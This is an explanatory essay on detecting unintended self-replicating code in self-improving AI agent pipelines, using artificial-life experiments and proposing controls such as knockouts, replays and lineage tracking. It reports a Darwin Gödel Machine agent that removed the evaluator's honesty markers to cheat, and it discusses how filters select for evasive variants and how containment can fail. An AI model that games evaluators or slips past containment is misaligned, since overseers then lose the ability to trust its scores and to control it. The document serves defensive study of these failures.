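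To check for that habit, developers would need to run real agents and choose the parents at random. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes such a control for simulated animals, called lockstep mode. It repeats the births and deaths recorded in an earlier run but assigns them to random animals, which still live and behave in the simulated world. Among language-model systems, the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues had a neutral version, and *Hyperagents* tried choosing parents at random, though only to compare test scores.

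Choosing parents at random doesn't remove all selection, because an agent that can't edit code still can't produce working children. Code that helps its carriers copy themselves would therefore keep its advantage, while code that only raises scores would lose it. Such a run is a good place to look for unintended replicators, provided the developers compare carriers with non-carriers and don't just note that a trait became common.

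Repeating a run from different random seeds is a simpler control. *In silico experimental evolution* recommends it for separating lucky events from systematic trends. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied the evolution of EQU, a bit-by-bit comparison of two numbers, in Avida. A single evolved lineage might have made some simpler operation seem essential to evolving EQU, so Lenski and colleagues ran 10 populations under each of 36 sets of rewards, each omitting one or two simpler operations. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations and at least once under every set, so none of the omitted operations or pairs was essential.

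Repeated pipeline runs are less independent than they look if they all use the same language model, so a trait that appears in every run might reflect only that model's tendencies.

### What does this part do?

Biologists find out what a gene does by disabling it. Lenski and colleagues did the same with the first organism in one population to perform EQU. They replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with one that does nothing, and tested each result. Replacing any one of 35 instructions left the program unable to perform EQU, although the last mutation before EQU appeared had changed only one.

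Lenski and colleagues also tested the effect of a mutation that occurred one step before EQU appeared. It had cut the organism's fitness by more than half and looked like an accident that the lineage had been lucky to survive. When they reversed it in the organism that performed EQU, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation had been necessary for EQU.

Knockouts can miss parts of a program that have a backup. One evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the shortest version the researchers could write by hand. It contained backups that took over when the researchers removed instructions one at a time. Single knockouts therefore give only a minimum count of the instructions a function uses. Testing pairs would find more of the backups, but a 60-instruction program has 1,770 pairs to test.

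Machine-learning researchers call this method ablation and mostly apply it to whole components of a system. To look for unintended replicators, a developer would remove one inherited piece of an agent's code and measure the agent's score, its performance on an evaluator the pipeline has never used, and the share of its children that work. If only the original score falls, the piece was probably an evaluator exploit. If the scores hold steady but fewer children work, the piece was helping its carrier reproduce. Removing a comment that tells later agents to preserve a block of code might change none of these measures, so the developer should also count how often children keep the block with and without the comment.

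Nobody seems to have published this full comparison on an archive of agents, and measuring small effects would require many children. In the main Darwin Gödel Machine run, 51% of children worked. To reliably distinguish that rate from 40%, a developer would need roughly 300 children of each version, far more than that run produced. If the knockout halved the rate, about 55 of each would be enough.

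### When did it arise?

If a pipeline stores its old variants, a developer can rescore a whole lineage on an unseen evaluator. Suppose an agent's ancestors improve steadily on both evaluators until one edit raises the original score by 20 points and leaves the new score unchanged. The developer can then check that edit for an exploit. Zhang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's first and best agents on benchmarks the system had not used for selection. Testing every ancestor between them in the same way would also show when a fault appeared.

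The date when a trait appeared may not explain why it appeared. An earlier change may have made it much more likely, as the harmful mutation did for EQU. To find such changes, researchers restart evolution from stored populations, many times from each date, and let it run again with different random events. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, measure a population's potential at time $t$ as

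$$P(t) = \frac{\text{replays from time } t \text{ in which the outcome evolves}}{\text{all replays from time } t}.$$

A sudden rise in $P$ marks the period when something important happened. In the best-known use of the method, Zachary Blount and colleagues studied a laboratory population of *E. coli* that had evolved the ability to feed on citrate. They revived frozen samples from earlier in its history and let them evolve for about 3,700 generations. Later samples were more likely to evolve the ability again, which suggested that a series of earlier mutations had made it more likely.

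Those earlier steps may not show up in the score. In their own genetic programming example, Ferguson and Lalejini found that a population's potential to solve its problem could rise without a matching rise in fitness. A chart of a pipeline's best scores might therefore not show the edit that made an exploit likely.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine's honesty experiment, for example, one agent removed the markers that the evaluator relied on. Researchers could restart that run 20 times from the beginning and 20 times from just before the agent removed the markers. If agents removed them in one replay from the beginning and 15 from the later point, some change between those two points had made this kind of cheating much more likely. If agents removed them in every replay from the beginning, the task would be the cause, and further replays would add little.

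Replaying the main Darwin Gödel Machine run twenty times from its midpoint would cost around $220,000. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest replaying from a few widely spaced points in the run first, then adding points only where the potential changes sharply. They also advise storing the whole population, because a sample can bias the results. For an archive, that includes every agent's score and number of children, since both affect which agents become parents. Many evolutionary programs can repeat a run exactly from its random seed, but a pipeline that uses a company's language model usually can't, so its developers have to save everything as it runs.

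A related experiment keeps one side of a contest fixed while the other evolves. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, the researchers saved Avida's hosts and parasites every 1,000 updates (an update is Avida's unit of time), which let them evolve hosts against a parasite population whose mix of types stayed as it had been halfway through an earlier run. In a pipeline where successful models become judges, developers could similarly freeze the judges at an early generation, though this proposal is also untested. If a trait spread only when its carriers could become judges, that would support the idea that carriers were selecting one another.

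### Can it reproduce?

An organism in Avida produces a child by issuing the divide command. Ofria and Wilke explain that the command fails if the parent has executed less than half of its own code or copied instructions into less than half of the child's memory. It also fails if the parent never reserved memory or if the child is too long or too short. *Divide settings* (2014), a page of Avida's documentation, explains that the copying and execution limits are meant to prevent "pathological offspring". Without a minimum for copying, a program could reserve memory and immediately split off a child made of filler.

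These limits check only the act of reproduction, so they would not catch a parent like Hintze's sterile mutant, whose children could not reproduce. To check the result, Avida can run an organism in a test environment. If the child differs from its parent, Avida tests the child too. By default, it goes through three levels of offspring before treating the original organism as unable to reproduce.

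The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a simple viability test in which an agent must be able to edit code before it enters the archive. A stricter test would require the agent to produce a child that can itself produce a working grandchild. The developers could reserve this test for agents about to become frequent parents, because running it on every agent would multiply the compute required.

Developers also need to check the old agents in an archive. Ofria and Wilke warn that when nothing in Avida dies, a population can lose all ability to copy itself and still appear on the screen, because nothing removes the sterile organisms. An archive that never deletes its agents could mislead developers in the same way. To avoid this, they could count an agent as alive only if it has recently produced a working child.

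Another Avida setting requires the parent to make an exact copy, after which the system may add mutations, so the parent cannot influence how its offspring vary. The closest pipeline counterpart is the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the first agent made every edit. That version scored well below the full system, so preventing candidates from producing their own successors may reduce performance.

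### Controls from the earlier cases

Many of the earlier experiments used controls that suit pipelines. "Untested" in the table means that nobody appears to have tried the control on a pipeline for this purpose.

| Control | Where it was used | Pipeline counterpart | Use in pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Tierra | A sandbox with no route to the host computer | Darwin Gödel Machine |
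| Isolated culture | Tierra | Testing whether an agent can reproduce without other agents' code | Untested |
| Tracer tokens | BFF soup | Unique tags on blocks of code and training examples | Untested |
| Replicator detector | BFF soup | Running a candidate repeatedly in fresh folders and searching for copies of its code | Untested |
| Protected code | EURISKO | Evaluator, scores and parent choice that candidates can't change | Darwin Gödel Machine |
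| Rules against clones | Autoconstructive evolution | Rejecting children that contain no working change | Untested |
| Randomised test | Avida | Fresh test cases that candidates can't predict | Untested against unwanted copying |
| Lineage tracking | Avida | A record of each variant's parent, its edits and the other agents' work it has read | Darwin Gödel Machine, for parents and edits |
| Conservative scoring | AlphaEvolve's sofa problem | Counting missing evidence as a failure | AlphaEvolve, on that problem |

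A replicator detector for model pipelines would need careful design, because Knierim and colleagues designed theirs for very short programs. An agent could rewrite its code so that the text differs but the effect is the same, and a search for matching text would miss the copy.

### Filters select for what evades them

Any control that removes some variants and keeps others is a form of selection. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that imperfect control of reproduction will select most strongly for traits that escape that control. This is how bacteria evolved resistance to antibiotics and insects evolved resistance to pesticides.

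Suppose a filter removes 99% of ordinary unwanted copiers in each round but none of an evasive variant, which starts at one for every million of them. After $n$ rounds, the ratio of evasive to ordinary copiers is

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.01^{\,n}}.$$

Evasive and ordinary copiers are equally common after three rounds, and after four there are 100 evasive copiers for every ordinary one. The better filter changes the population faster than a weaker one that removed half of the ordinary copiers each round, which would take about 20 rounds to make the two equally common.

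If a filter is applied to a million ordinary copiers and one that evades it, and none of them multiplies, only two copiers remain after three rounds. The filter has then done a great deal of good. The danger is that the survivors multiply between rounds. If they fill the space again, the population will soon consist almost entirely of copiers that the filter can't detect, and developers will see that it no longer finds anything.

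A small pipeline probably wouldn't contain a one-in-a-million variant, since the chance of having one in a run of 80 agents is less than one in 10,000. But that calculation suits random mutation better than a language model, which can read about a check and write a way around it. The agent that removed the honesty markers needed only two edits in its lineage.

Adding an independent check helps mainly by making evasion rarer. If one variant in a million evades each of two checks, independently, only one in a trillion evades both. If the checks share a weakness, so that one in 100 variants that evade one check also evade the other, the rate rises to one in 100 million. Two judges from the same model family might be evaded by the same variants even more often.

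The timing of the checks also matters. If candidates can reproduce after passing only the first check, those that evade it will multiply, and each descendant will have another chance to evade the second. Applying both checks before any candidate reproduces removes these extra chances.

Varying the test questions can stop candidates from recognising them, but it doesn't reliably catch behaviour that appears only some of the time, as Ofria found in Avida.

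Some checks should measure variants without removing any. If developers rescore an archive on a hidden evaluator but never use the results to choose parents, exploiting that evaluator's flaws gives a variant no reproductive advantage. Developers can still stop the whole run when the hidden and ordinary scores diverge. But if they keep restarting with new seeds until a run passes, they are using the hidden evaluator to select among runs.

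Isolating candidates from the evaluator and the copying machinery differs from filtering them because a variant that cannot write to the archive gains no advantage from trying. *Robot Evolution* proposes a physical version, in which robots could reproduce only at a central facility that counts them, tests them and can shut the process down. In a pipeline, one separate service could hold the only permission to add archive entries or start new agents.

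Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over reproduction to be "absolute and complete". That aim makes sense, but no engineer can guarantee it, as OpenAI learned from the message board of July 2026. If a barrier has an unknown gap, selection favours whatever gets through it. Developers therefore need logs that the agents can't alter and tests for copies in places where none should exist.

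### What developers have described so far

The best-documented pipeline controls concern containment and record-keeping. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in sandboxes with strict time limits and restricted network access. They also kept an archive that let them return to an earlier version. Their main comparison runs tested what made scores rise, but not whether some inherited code spread for reasons other than its score.

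The Red Queen Gödel Machine and AIDE² add controls on the evaluator. These controls reduce the chance that a cheat will take over an archive, but they would not catch code that helps its carriers reproduce when their scores are ordinary.

OpenAI described stronger containment in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), after a research model gained limited internet access and the company paused training of its most capable models. Its frontier training now has no live internet access, and it continually uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

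These measures limit what a model can reach while it is running. They would have made the July attack on Hugging Face harder, but cutting off the internet alone would not have closed the message board, which was on an internal system. They also don't stop one model from passing a trait to the next through generated training data, which doesn't require a network connection. Using models to test the containment is sensible, as long as people or unrelated models test it too, since similar models may overlook the same gap.

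Regulatory proposals come closer to tracking inheritance. In a PNAS paper whose abstract The Living Library reprints, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call for treating model variants as genetic material and controlling when they may replicate. Rana and Singh would require developers to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tools, merged models and the models that assign rewards. They also want each agent variant to have a digital signature that its developer can revoke, and a separate system to log risky tool calls.

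Nobody has tested whether these proposals catch unintended replicators, and Rana and Singh present no data. A fair trial would plant a harmless replicator, such as a comment that asks later agents to preserve it, in some copies of a pipeline and not in others. Investigators who didn't know which copies contained it would try to find it using the lineage records, shadow runs and knockouts. The trial would measure how often each control missed the replicator and how often it raised a false alarm.
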